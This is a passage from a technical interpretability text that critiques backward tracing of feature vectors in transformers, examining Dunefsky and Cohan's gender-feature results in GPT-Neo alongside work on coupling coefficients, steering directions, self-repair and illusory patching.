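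$$\sum_j \big(A'_{ij} c'_j - A_{ij} c_j\big) = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,\frac{c_j + c'_j}{2} \;+\; \sum_j \frac{A_{ij} + A'_{ij}}{2}\,(c'_j - c_j),$$

where the primes mark the second prompt. The sum with the differences in attention is the part that a backward trace leaves unexplained.

Suppose a head attends to a male name with a weight of 0.6 and a dot product of −5, and to a female name with a weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 5. If the other positions contribute nothing, the head's contribution rises from −3 with the male name to 2.5 with the female name. Although the weights differ, the attention part of this change is zero, so the trace explains the whole change. In the Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob example, the attention part makes up the entire change of 16.

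Researchers can confirm the result by intervening on a head, giving it the attention pattern from one prompt and the values from the other, then doing the reverse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports both swaps for individual heads. In one arrangement of its prompts, swapping what a head wrote recovered 0.88 of the effect on the paper's scale, and swapping its pattern recovered 0.35. These add up to more than 1, so they are not separate shares of a total. In another arrangement, both swaps had substantial effects.

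*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports an experiment on a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly. An intervention on the model's state raised accuracy from 39.2% to 99.7%. Copying only the resulting attention patterns into the unaltered model raised accuracy to 61.6%, which is about 37% of the full improvement. A trace that held the attention patterns fixed would have missed at least that part of the improvement.

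The check should cover interventions on the feature vector as well as differences between prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that changing an activation along a learned direction can increase attention to a position even when replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt would not. Freezing the attention weights during the intervention separates this effect from the effect through the values.

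The result of the check also depends on which prompts are contrasted. If the only change is from "Sally" to "Mary" throughout, the induction head attends to the same position as before and the check reveals no problem, even though the trace doesn't explain how the head found the name. A second pair of prompts should therefore change the cue, for example by ending in "Uncle" instead of "Aunt". If the attention part is large for either pair, the researcher needs to explain the scores of the heads responsible. QK attribution gives the most readable explanation if autoencoders exist for the model. Otherwise, ACC++ is the better choice. Contrastive covariance is the simplest way to test a specific guess about what the head matches.

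## Comparing feature vectors: pronouns and occupations in GPT-Neo

Tracing two observables back to the same layer gives two vectors in the same space. If the vectors are similar, the model may be using the same information for both outputs. Dunefsky and Cohan make this comparison for gender in GPT-Neo-1.3B and conclude that the model uses one gender feature to predict both the pronoun and the occupation that follow a name. Their evidence is mostly high cosine similarities, which could also arise because the vectors passed through the same heads.

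### Cosine similarity and the coupling coefficient

The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{y_1 \cdot y_2}{\lVert y_1 \rVert\,\lVert y_2 \rVert} .$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, so it can't tell us how large one dot product will be when we know the other. For that, Dunefsky and Cohan define the coupling coefficient from $y_1$ to $y_2$:

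$$C(y_1, y_2) = \frac{y_1 \cdot y_2}{\lVert y_1 \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert y_2 \rVert}{\lVert y_1 \rVert}\cos\theta .$$

For $y_1 = (2,0)$ and $y_2 = (1,1)$, the cosine is 0.71. The coupling coefficient is 0.5 from $y_1$ to $y_2$ and 1 from $y_2$ to $y_1$. The product of the two coefficients is always the squared cosine, here 0.5.

Theorem 2 of the paper gives the coefficient its meaning. Suppose that an activation $x$ has length $s$ and a dot product of $k$ with $y_1$, and is equally likely to be any vector that meets these two conditions. Then

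$$\mathbb{E}[x \cdot y_2] = k\,C(y_1, y_2),$$

and the largest and smallest possible values of $x \cdot y_2$ are

$$\frac{\lVert y_2 \rVert}{\lVert y_1 \rVert}\Big(k\cos\theta \pm \sin\theta\,\sqrt{s^2\lVert y_1 \rVert^2 - k^2}\Big).$$

The expected value takes only a few lines to derive. Split $x$ into a part along $y_1$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it:

$$x = \frac{k}{\lVert y_1 \rVert^2}\,y_1 + r .$$

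The conditions on $x$ fix the first part and the length of $r$, but not the direction of $r$. For every allowed $r$, $-r$ is equally likely, so $r \cdot y_2$ averages to zero. The average of $x \cdot y_2$ is therefore the dot product of the first part with $y_2$, $k\,(y_1 \cdot y_2)/\lVert y_1 \rVert^2$. The value of $x \cdot y_2$ is largest or smallest when $r$ is parallel to the part of $y_2$ that is perpendicular to $y_1$.

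These extremes can be far apart. For example, suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.95, and an activation of length 50 has a dot product of 5 with the first. Its expected dot product with the second is 4.75, but it could be anywhere from −10.8 to 20.3. In 2,048 dimensions, the typical deviation from 4.75 is only about 0.34 if the rest of the activation points in a random direction, because very little of its length then lies along any one direction.

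That small deviation depends on the theorem's assumption that activations spread evenly in all directions. Real activations don't, since some directions vary far more than others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the least-squares line that predicts $x \cdot y_2$ from $x \cdot y_1$ has the slope

$$\frac{y_1^T \Sigma\, y_2}{y_1^T \Sigma\, y_1},$$

which equals the coupling coefficient if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. In that case the $r^2$ of the fit, the share of the variance it explains, also equals the squared cosine. Both predictions can be checked against data.

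### Subject and object pronouns

Dunefsky and Cohan computed vectors for two observables, " she" minus " he" and " her" minus " him", at every attention head. The cosine between the two vectors was highest at heads 17::14 (0.988), 18::11 (0.983), 15::13 (0.982) and 13::11 (0.935), which are also the four heads with the longest vectors for both observables. They then compared the vectors for two longer paths that start at head 6::6, one for each observable, and found a cosine of 0.952. The subject-pronoun path runs through 9::1 and 13::11, while the object-pronoun path goes straight to 13::11.

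To test the coupling coefficients, they ran the model on about a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, and recorded the dot product of every token's activation with each vector. They then fitted a line that predicts the object-pronoun value from the subject-pronoun value. The table also lists the squared cosine, which is the $r^2$ that evenly spread activations would give.

| Vectors compared at | Coupling coefficient | Fitted slope | Squared cosine | $r^2$ of the fit |
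|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17::14 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| 15::13 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| 13::11 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.819 |
| 6::6, longer paths | not computed | not reported | 0.906 | 0.861 |

The coefficients are within 8% of the slopes, and the fit improves as the cosine rises, as the theorem predicts. All four values of $r^2$ are a little below the squared cosine, so the activations depart from an even spread, but not by much along these directions.

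The coefficients don't quite match the vector lengths and cosines the paper reports, which give 0.67 for 17::14, 0.76 for 15::13 and 0.73 for 13::11. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may come from how the two calculations handled normalization, though a single rescaling wouldn't account for it because the three gaps differ in proportion. The recalculated coefficients are 5% to 13% below the slopes, so they are still decent estimates of the slopes.

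Both quantities in each fit are dot products with the same activations, and two nearly parallel vectors give nearly proportional dot products on almost any text. The fit therefore tests how activations are distributed rather than how the model predicts pronouns. Within a single head, the proportionality carries over to the head's contributions because both observables share its attention weights. It needn't hold for the whole output, which also depends on every other path.

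### From pronouns to occupations

For the occupation observable, which contrasts words like " nurse" with words like " programmer", path patching on one pair of prompts pointed to many relevant paths that begin at the name. Some first pass through the MLP in layer 1. They all go through 6::6 and then 9::1 before continuing through various later components, including several MLPs. Dunefsky and Cohan report that the vectors for these continuations were all very similar.

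They then compared the occupation vector at the input to 6::6 with the subject-pronoun vector for the path 6::6, 9::1, 13::11, and found a cosine similarity of 0.966. When they carried both vectors one step further back, through the layer-1 MLP, the similarity rose to 0.977. They argue that the 0.966 similarity was enough to infer that the model uses gendered information to predict occupations, and they treat their look at individual tokens as a sanity check. If they are right, altering this feature to reduce the occupational bias would also damage pronoun prediction.

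For that check, they searched the same million tokens for those with the highest and lowest dot products with the occupation vector. The thirty highest are all women's names or pieces of them. The top token is "abeth" in "Elisabeth", with a score of 18.4, and others include " Helen", " Catherine", " Mary" and the "ine" of "Josephine". The token " husband" has the lowest score, −12.1, and appears eight times in the bottom thirty. Half of the bottom thirty are " husband", " male", " brother", " son" and " his". The rest are titles and parts of names, such as " Prince", " Edward" and the "cer" of "Chaucer".

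The lists suggest that the vector responds more to the gender associated with a token than to the gender of the person described. The top thirty include " Rita" from the giant Rita Gawr of Arthurian legend and "ie" from the painter Thomas Millie Dow. The bottom thirty include " King" from Mary King's Close in Edinburgh, "onson" from Miss Sarah Ponsonby, and " Count" from "Countess", since the model has not yet processed the rest of that word. The pattern could reflect the early layer, since the model has had only six layers to combine a surname with the text before it.

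The lists have two problems as evidence. Nearly all the excerpts appear to come from travel writing about Britain, so the top and bottom tokens represent a narrow range of text. The paper also prints the same thirty top tokens, with the same scores, for the occupation vector and the pronoun vector. Two different vectors would not match to three decimal places on thirty tokens, so one list is probably a copying error. The bottom lists have different scores and share 25 of their 30 entries. We would expect that overlap from a cosine of 0.966, so it isn't independent evidence that the two tasks use the same feature.

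### Whether the shared path makes the vectors alike

The occupation and pronoun vectors went back through the same two heads. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two vectors just after 9::1, then, normalization aside, the vectors at the input to 6::6 are

$$y_1 = W_{6::6}^T\, W_{9::1}^T\, v_1, \qquad y_2 = W_{6::6}^T\, W_{9::1}^T\, v_2 .$$

Multiplying two unrelated vectors by the same matrices can make them similar. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, which stretches the first entry tenfold, turns them into $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, whose cosine is $99/101 \approx 0.98$. A chain of milder matrices can do the same. With $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, the cosine is 0.80 after one multiplication, 0.98 after two, and above 0.99 after three.

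When one singular value of a matrix is much larger than the rest, most inputs come out mostly along a single direction. If this is true of 6::6 and 9::1 combined, the cosine of 0.966 reflects those two heads and is almost no evidence about pronouns or occupations. " cat" minus " dog" might then give the same direction. In one sense the model would still use one feature for both tasks, but only because everything that travels along this path depends on that feature.

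Some of the reported results are consistent with this. The different continuations after 9::1 all gave similar vectors, and the cosine rose after one more shared step. The pronoun observables also end up more similar than they start. In early experiments on the same model, Dunefsky found a cosine of 0.57 between " she" minus " he" and " her" minus " him" in the final residual stream, before either had passed through a head.

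Other results from those experiments count against the objection, at least for single heads. Dunefsky compared " actress" minus " actor" with " nurse" minus " programmer". When carried back through 6::6 alone, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.06, so 6::6 does not map every vector to the same direction. Their cosine was only 0.49 for head 15::13, where the objection seemed more plausible because both pronoun vectors had a cosine of about 0.95 with the strongest input direction of its OV matrix. These results don't cover the combination of 6::6 and 9::1, which produced the 0.966.

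Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, also give reason to doubt that heads generally have only one important direction. They split heads into singular directions and learned which ones a task needs. A single head, such as a name mover, carried several overlapping functions along different directions, although each task needed only a few of those directions. They also found directions that consistently push the prediction towards " he" or " she", and could control the prediction by rescaling the signal along them.

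### The missing control

Tracing unrelated observables back along the same path would settle this directly. A researcher could take a thousand random pairs of tokens, trace each logit difference back through 9::1 and 6::6, and record the absolute cosine with the pronoun vector. The absolute value is needed because a random pair is equally likely to give a positive or negative cosine. If the typical result is 0.1, then 0.966 is strong evidence of a connection between pronouns and occupations, but if it is 0.95, the comparison is uninformative. Dunefsky and Cohan report no such control, although it needs only matrix multiplications on a path of attention heads.

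The objection requires the two heads' combined matrix to be very uneven. If the matrix treated its 128 dimensions equally, unrelated vectors would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.09. If one direction instead accounted for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values, with the rest spread thinly over the others, two random vectors would typically have an absolute cosine of roughly 0.7. That share would have to be about 99% for the typical cosine to reach 0.95. A product of two heads could be this uneven, but I wouldn't assume it.

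Random token pairs are a better comparison than random vectors because the unembedding vectors of real tokens are related. Pairs that fit the same prompt, such as " lawyer" minus " chef", would be a stricter test because they share more with the occupation observable. Even if every observable produced a vector along the gender direction, one that had little to do with gender could produce a much shorter vector. The control should therefore start from observables whose directions in the final stream have equal length, and report both the cosine and the length of the resulting vector.

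The closest precedent is from image models. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested methods that carry relevance back through a network. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, carried these back and measured how similar they became. On 200 images, with five random vectors for each, the vectors reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 under most of the methods. One method gave almost identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same picture.

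Sixt and colleagues proved why this happens for one family of rules. These rules multiply by matrices with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which sends every vector to the same line. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) extends the explanation to rules that don't meet this requirement.

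Ordinary gradients did not converge in the image models. This is somewhat reassuring, since a trace through heads with fixed attention is a gradient along one path, and OV matrices have entries of both signs. But in a network with a residual stream, the full gradient at each layer is the layer's own contribution plus the identity matrix, which passes vectors back unchanged. A trace along a single path multiplies only the heads' matrices, without the identity, so it is less protected against this kind of collapse.

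### What the tokens add

The top tokens show that the shared direction separates women's names from words for men. This rules out one version of the objection, that the path forces every observable into the same meaningless direction. Path patching also shows that changing the name affects the occupation logits through this path. Together these results support Dunefsky and Cohan's conclusion better than the cosine does. They concluded that information about gender travels from the name through 6::6 and 9::1 and influences both predictions.

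They don't show that the occupation task requires this particular feature. If the path carries only gender, every observable sent back along it will have women's names among its top tokens. The two prompts also favoured gender, because they contrasted a male name with a female one. A contrast between names common among older and younger people might have led to other paths and another feature.

A list of top tokens also shows when a dot product is large, but not what the direction does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label based on strongly activating text may describe when a feature is active rather than what it causes. The paper compares steering along a feature with steering along random directions of equal strength, using 5 random directions in most settings and 50 in one. A similar comparison with random directions would be a suitable control for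 a traced vector.

### Reading directions and writing directions

Even if the two tasks do share a vector, that vector is the direction the path reads, and the model may write gender into the stream along a different one. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with two measurement channels. The first records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

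$$x_1 = g + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

To recover $g$, we subtract the second channel from the first, so the reading direction is $(1,-1)$. But a change in $g$ affects only the first channel, so the writing direction is $(1,0)$. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. Anyone who assumed the reading direction shows where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it.

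The same can happen in a residual stream. Suppose the gender of a name overlaps there with an unrelated property, such as whether the name starts a sentence. A path that needs only gender has to subtract the other property, so its feature vector will include a component unrelated to gender. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to the channel with no information about the classes as to the informative one. Because the two channels' noise is correlated, the extra weight raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

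For a linear readout, multiplying the reading direction $y$ by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the corresponding writing direction, up to scale:

$$a \propto \Sigma\, y .$$

If $g$ and $d$ are independent and each has a variance of 1, then

$$\Sigma\,y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

as it should be. This conversion requires activations from real text, so it gives up the advantage of working from the weights alone. It also makes comparisons harder, because multiplying by $\Sigma$ pulls vectors towards the directions in which the activations vary most. Sixt and colleagues found strong convergence in an attribution method built on such writing directions. Two of them can therefore look alike for a reason that has nothing to do with either task.

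The distinction affects how we interpret low cosines as well as high ones. On text where $d$ is always 0, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ give the same dot products, although their cosine is only 0.71. Two tasks can thus use the same information through rather different vectors. The slope and $r^2$ of the fit on real tokens would reveal this, so they are worth computing even when the cosine is low.

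A similar gap exists at the last layer, before any tracing through heads. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes work by Park and colleagues that gives each concept two representations. One is the difference between the unembedding vectors of two words, such as " she" and " he", where a backward trace starts. The other is the change in the model's final activation when the concept changes. A special inner product, which Park and colleagues estimate from the covariance of the unembedding vectors, converts one into the other.

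Experiments on trained directions show that the difference matters in practice. For image classifiers, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that the weights of a linear classifier detect a concept accurately but do not match the direction of its signal. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), also on vision networks, finds separate directions for reading and writing each concept. The reading direction locates the concept in the image, and moving along the writing direction tests how the concept affects the prediction.

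For language models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It studies truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each concept, it compares directions ranging from a classifier adjusted for the covariance of the activations to the plain difference between the average activations of the two classes. It measures how well each direction detects the concept and how strongly it steers the model, with the side effect on neutral text held constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference of averages or closer to it than the best direction for detection. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when both tests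 used matched texts.

Sadeghi and Becker did not test vectors traced back from logits. Adding a traced vector to the activations will certainly change what its path receives, but it may not be the most efficient way to change the model's representation of gender, and it may disturb other components. In the example with $g$ and $d$, adding $(1,-1)$ to the stream raises this path's reading by 2, but it also lowers $d$ by 1 for any component that reads $d$ from the second entry. Adding $(1,0)$ raises the path's reading by 1 and leaves $d$ unchanged. It therefore makes sense for a steering experiment to compare the traced vector with the average difference between activations on female and male names.

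## Testing whether the vector explains the behaviour

Tracing produces a vector that may explain why the model gave a certain output. The easiest test is whether the vector's dot product with the activations predicts that output. This requires no change to the model, but a vector can predict an output without helping to cause it. Stronger tests alter the activations and measure the effect on the output. These can also mislead, because the model may compute the output differently when its activations are altered.

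### Predicting the output

Dunefsky and Cohan tested their occupation vector on 600 prompts, made by inserting 200 names into each of three templates. The names were the 100 most common male and 100 most common female names that form a single token. For each prompt, they took the dot product of the vector with the activation at the name, just before layer 6, and compared it with the model's score on the occupation observable. A linear fit on the dot product explained 88% of the variation in the score ($r^2 = 0.88$).

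This is a high figure for a vector that needed almost no data. But the prompts form two well-separated groups, which makes a high $r^2$ easier to reach. The average score was 5.01 for female names and −2.95 for male names, so each group's average lies 3.98 from the midpoint. A variable that recorded only the gender of the name would have

$$r^2 = \frac{3.98^2}{3.98^2 + s^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. With $s$ at about 1.5, this simple label would also reach 0.88. The paper doesn't report the correlation within each group, which would show whether the vector also predicts why one woman's name gets a higher score than another's.

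The correlation also doesn't depend on scale. Halving the vector's length would leave $r^2$ unchanged, so we can't tell from it whether the traced path accounts for most of the 8-logit gap between the groups or only a little of it.

### Comparison with trained vectors

Dunefsky and Cohan compared their method with two standard ways of finding a direction from data: regression, and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For the code task, they scored each vector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random snippet in one language above a random snippet in the other. Random ranking would score 0.5.

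| Task | Measure | Traced vector | Regression | Mean difference | Training data for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " she" minus " he" | $r^2$ | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 60 prompts |
| Political party | $r^2$ | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.061 | 60 of 80 politicians |
| C or Python | AUC | 0.9974 | 0.9971 | 0.9052 | 50 code snippets |

Regression and the traced vector tie on pronouns and code because the comparison uses the amount of data regression needed to match the vector, which was 60 prompts for pronouns and 50 snippets for code. The vector therefore saves the researcher from collecting about 50 or 60 examples on these tasks. That is useful when examples are scarce, but a template and a list of names can produce 60 prompts in seconds. The paper doesn't report whether regression outperforms the vector with more data.

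On pronouns, two vectors from different methods predict the output equally well, so prediction alone can't show which one the model uses. The evidence that the model uses the traced vector comes from the weights that produced it.

Political party is the only task where the traced vector clearly beats regression, and the comparison is uneven. Dunefsky and Cohan trained the regression on 60 politicians and scored it on the other 20, but they scored the traced vector on all 80. Using all 80 is legitimate because the traced vector had no training set. However, the two scores cover different sets of people, and the regression's is based on only 20. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.63 for the regression's $r^2$ and 0.26 to 0.58 for the traced vector's. Scoring both on the same held-out politicians, over many different splits, would be fairer.

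The party vector comes from head 15::8 and the code vector from head 16::9. The paper says that path patching was used to find important paths, but it doesn't explain how the researchers chose these two heads out of 384. If they had tried every head on the 80 politicians and kept the best, they would in effect have trained on the test data. Luck alone would not produce a score of 0.427, since the best of 384 unrelated variables would typically reach an $r^2$ of only about 0.11 on 80 points. But picking the best of many heads that all carry some information could still inflate the score. Choosing the head on half of the politicians and testing it on the rest would avoid this problem.

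The code result is the hardest to interpret as an explanation because it doesn't involve the model's output. It shows that the vector detects Python very well, but not whether the model uses the vector to choose how to end a line.

### Contribution and causal effect

Like direct logit attribution, a trace measures a contribution, while the causal effect of altering a path also depends on how the rest of the model responds. *The Hydra Effect* separates the two parts of that effect. To measure the direct effect of replacing a component's output, the researcher holds every other component at its original value. To measure the total effect, they let all later components recompute. Normalization aside,

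$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{change in what later components write}.$$

The direct-effect test can be applied to a traced path by removing the signal along that path while keeping everything else frozen. If the path contains only attention heads, and their attention patterns and the normalization are fixed, the output must fall by exactly the predicted contribution, so the test can catch a programming error but can't reveal anything new about the model. The test is more informative when the path crosses an MLP, because any difference between the predicted and actual change then measures the error of the linear approximation.

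A contribution can also be correct without explaining the task, as with the layer-0 components that get high credit on any prompt. Chen and colleagues also used their control prompts, which have no repeated name, to count how often each head appeared among the inputs to known parts of the indirect-object circuit. In layers 2 to 6, the circuit's heads appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often than on the original prompts, while the strongest other heads dropped by at most 19 points. In layers 7 and 8, the circuit's heads dropped by only about 15 points, so the comparison no longer distinguished them from other heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that contributions complement interventions but don't replace them.

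The same comparison would work for a pronoun trace. A path that adds 2 to the " she" logit difference after every name, male or female, contributes to the output but can't explain why the model's answer depends on the name.

### Adding the vector to male names

The main intervention in *Observable Propagation* is the experiment described earlier, which pushes the activations of male names towards those of female names. Dunefsky and Cohan paired 300 prompts containing male names with 300 containing female names. Let $\hat y$ be the occupation vector at unit length, and let $x_m$ and $x_f$ be the activations at the two names before layer 6. They computed

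$$y' = \big((x_f - x_m)\cdot \hat y\big)\,\hat y$$

and added it to $x_m$. The altered activation then has the same dot product with $\hat y$ as the female one and is unchanged in every perpendicular direction. A linear model that read only this dot product would then give the female prompt's output. They also tried adding $2y'$, and repeated that stronger version on the pronoun prompts.

| Measure | Male name | Male name with $y'$ | Male name with $2y'$ | Female name |
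|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation score, average | −2.95 | −0.55 | 4.88 | 5.01 |
| Average distance from the paired female prompt | 7.99 | 5.62 | 1.32 | 0 |
| " she" minus " he", average | −5.14 | not reported | 4.88 | 5.04 |
| Average distance from the paired female prompt | 10.18 | not reported | 2.15 | 0 |

Adding $y'$ closes 30% of the gap in the occupation score, and adding $2y'$ closes 98%. (It is a coincidence that both scores with $2y'$ round to 4.88.)

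The vector $y'$ may have fallen so far short because the model responds nonlinearly, because it also uses gender information in directions perpendicular to $\hat y$, or both. If the perpendicular directions were the whole explanation, the response along $\hat y$ would be linear, and $2y'$ would close 60% of the gap. It closed 98%, so the response curves upward. A quadratic curve through the three averages has an initial slope of only 0.88 logits per $y'$, so a gradient taken at the male activation would predict a change of 1.8 logits from $2y'$. The actual change was 7.8. Three points can't establish the shape of the curve, but they show that one gradient is a poor guide to changes of this size.

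A straight line still fits with an $r^2$ of 0.88 because the 600 prompts sit mostly in two clusters, and a line can fit two clusters well whatever the model does between them. Across unaltered prompts, the score is 8 logits higher at the female value of the dot product than at the male value. Forcing the same change on a male prompt raises the score by only 2.4 logits. The rest of the difference comes from everything else that differs between male and female names, which the correlation doesn't separate from the vector's effect.

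The 98% also needs careful reading. Adding $2y'$ overshoots the female value by as much as the activation originally fell short of it, so the model receives an input that an ordinary female name would not give it. Individual prompts miss the female score by 1.32 on average, but the average score is only 0.13 below it because errors in both directions largely cancel. The experiment also doesn't isolate the traced path, because the added vector stays in the residual stream at the name, where every later component can read it, not only head 6::6. A narrower test would add $y'$ only to the value input of 6::6. The paper doesn't report the effect of adding a random vector of the same length.

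On the pronoun prompts with male names, the $2y'$ push switched the model from preferring " he" by odds of about 170 to 1 to preferring " she" by about 130 to 1. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that altering activations to reduce occupational bias may inevitably damage the model where it uses the same features for wanted and unwanted outputs.

That conclusion is plausible for this vector at this position, but the experiment is an extreme version of debiasing. It gives men the occupations the model associates with women, while removing the bias would give both groups similar scores. Adding $y'$ once already brings the occupation score for male names close to zero. The paper doesn't report how this smaller change affects pronouns, which matters most for judging the practical trade-off. It might also be possible to intervene after head 9::1, where the paper's tracing finds that the pronoun and occupation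 paths separate.

### When later layers compensate

Adding a direction shows that it can change the output. To test whether the direction is necessary, the researcher has to remove it, but the rest of the model may then compensate.

*The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they disabled attention layer 18. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the likeliest token, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

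If a path contributes 2.0 logits and later layers restore 70% of that, removing the path lowers the output by only 0.6 logits. Looking only at the total effect would therefore underestimate the path's contribution by a factor of more than three. The size of the error varies with depth. The later layers' response was most predictable at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the response's variance. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, and the last layers had few layers after them to respond.

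An earlier study of GPT-2 Small found backup heads that behave like this and suggested that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. The researchers suggest that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would reward robustness, but they call this conjecture.

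A removal with zero total effect therefore has at least three possible explanations. The path may carry nothing the output depends on. Later layers may always erase what it writes, as they do for head 0::2 in Janiak and colleagues' model. Or the path may matter in the intact model, with a backup taking over only when the path is removed. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can record what the later components write before and after the removal. A backup head that starts contributing only afterwards is a sign of self-repair, which means the path contributes without being necessary.

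### When patching creates the effect

Patching along a single direction can make the opposite error and produce an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how. Take activations with two entries, where later components read only the second entry and the two prompts differ only in the first:

$$x_A = (1, 0), \qquad x_B = (-1, 0).$$

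Replacing all of $x_B$ with $x_A$ has no effect on the output, because the second entry is 0 in both. Now patch only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The dot products with $v$ differ by $\sqrt2$, so the patched activation is

$$x_B + \sqrt2\, v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second entry is now 1, and the output changes. The first entry differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The patch transferred that difference to the second entry, which later components read but which was inactive on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the second entry a dormant direction.

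Makelov and colleagues found an illusory direction in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 Small, $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Any of these that differ between the prompts can supply the half of an illusory direction that has no effect. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they found a direction there for the same name information whose role held up in further experiments.

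In a reply disputing this interpretation, Wu and colleagues argued that explanations most people would accept can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the reported cases came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. The example above can also be described as two directions whose effects cancel whenever the whole activation changes. If the model really maintains such a pair, patching one of them reveals something true about how the model works. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

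*Whose Effect Is It?* offers a way to measure the problem without settling that question. It compares the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $w$ is the gradient of the output, then to first order the effect of patching along a unit vector $d$ is

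$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta),$$

while patching the whole activation gives $w \cdot \Delta$. The largest possible effect of a single direction is $\frac12\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$, for the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. In the small example, $w = (0,1)$ and $\Delta = (2,0)$, so the whole activation gives 0 and the diagonal gives 1.

The paper tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired answer. Across 14 models, the usual training objective gave directions whose median effect just before the output was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of changing the entire input. When the researchers changed only the objective, to match the effect of changing the entire input, the median came within 3% of that effect. Most of the excess therefore comes from the usual objective, which keeps rewarding larger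 effects. Inside six smaller models, the usual objective gave a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

A traced vector points along $w$, at least for the path it describes, and setting $d = w/\lVert w \rVert$ in the formula gives exactly $w \cdot \Delta$. So in the linear approximation, patching by the matched amount along a traced vector can't have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The paper's measurements just before the output agree with this. The limit no longer holds when the researcher adds twice the matched amount, or when components off the path also depend on the direction.

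The occupation experiment also lacks a comparison with replacing the whole activation. By layer 6, earlier heads may have copied some information about the name to later tokens, so replacing the whole activation at the name might not close the full 8-logit gap. If it closed half the gap, the 30% from $y'$ would be 60% of what was available at that position.

### Whether a path belongs to the task

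A path can pass all these tests even if the model uses the same components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* checks for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Its six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the examples. Their measure of consistency, called reuse, is the average share of a single example's units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, then

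$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B.$$

A specificity gap of zero means removing a task's own circuit does no more damage than removing another task's. The table gives the median reuse and average specificity gap for two ways of scoring units, RelP and edge attribution patching averaged over inputs.

| Units | Scoring method | Reuse | Specificity gap, percentage points |
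|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | Edge attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | Edge attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

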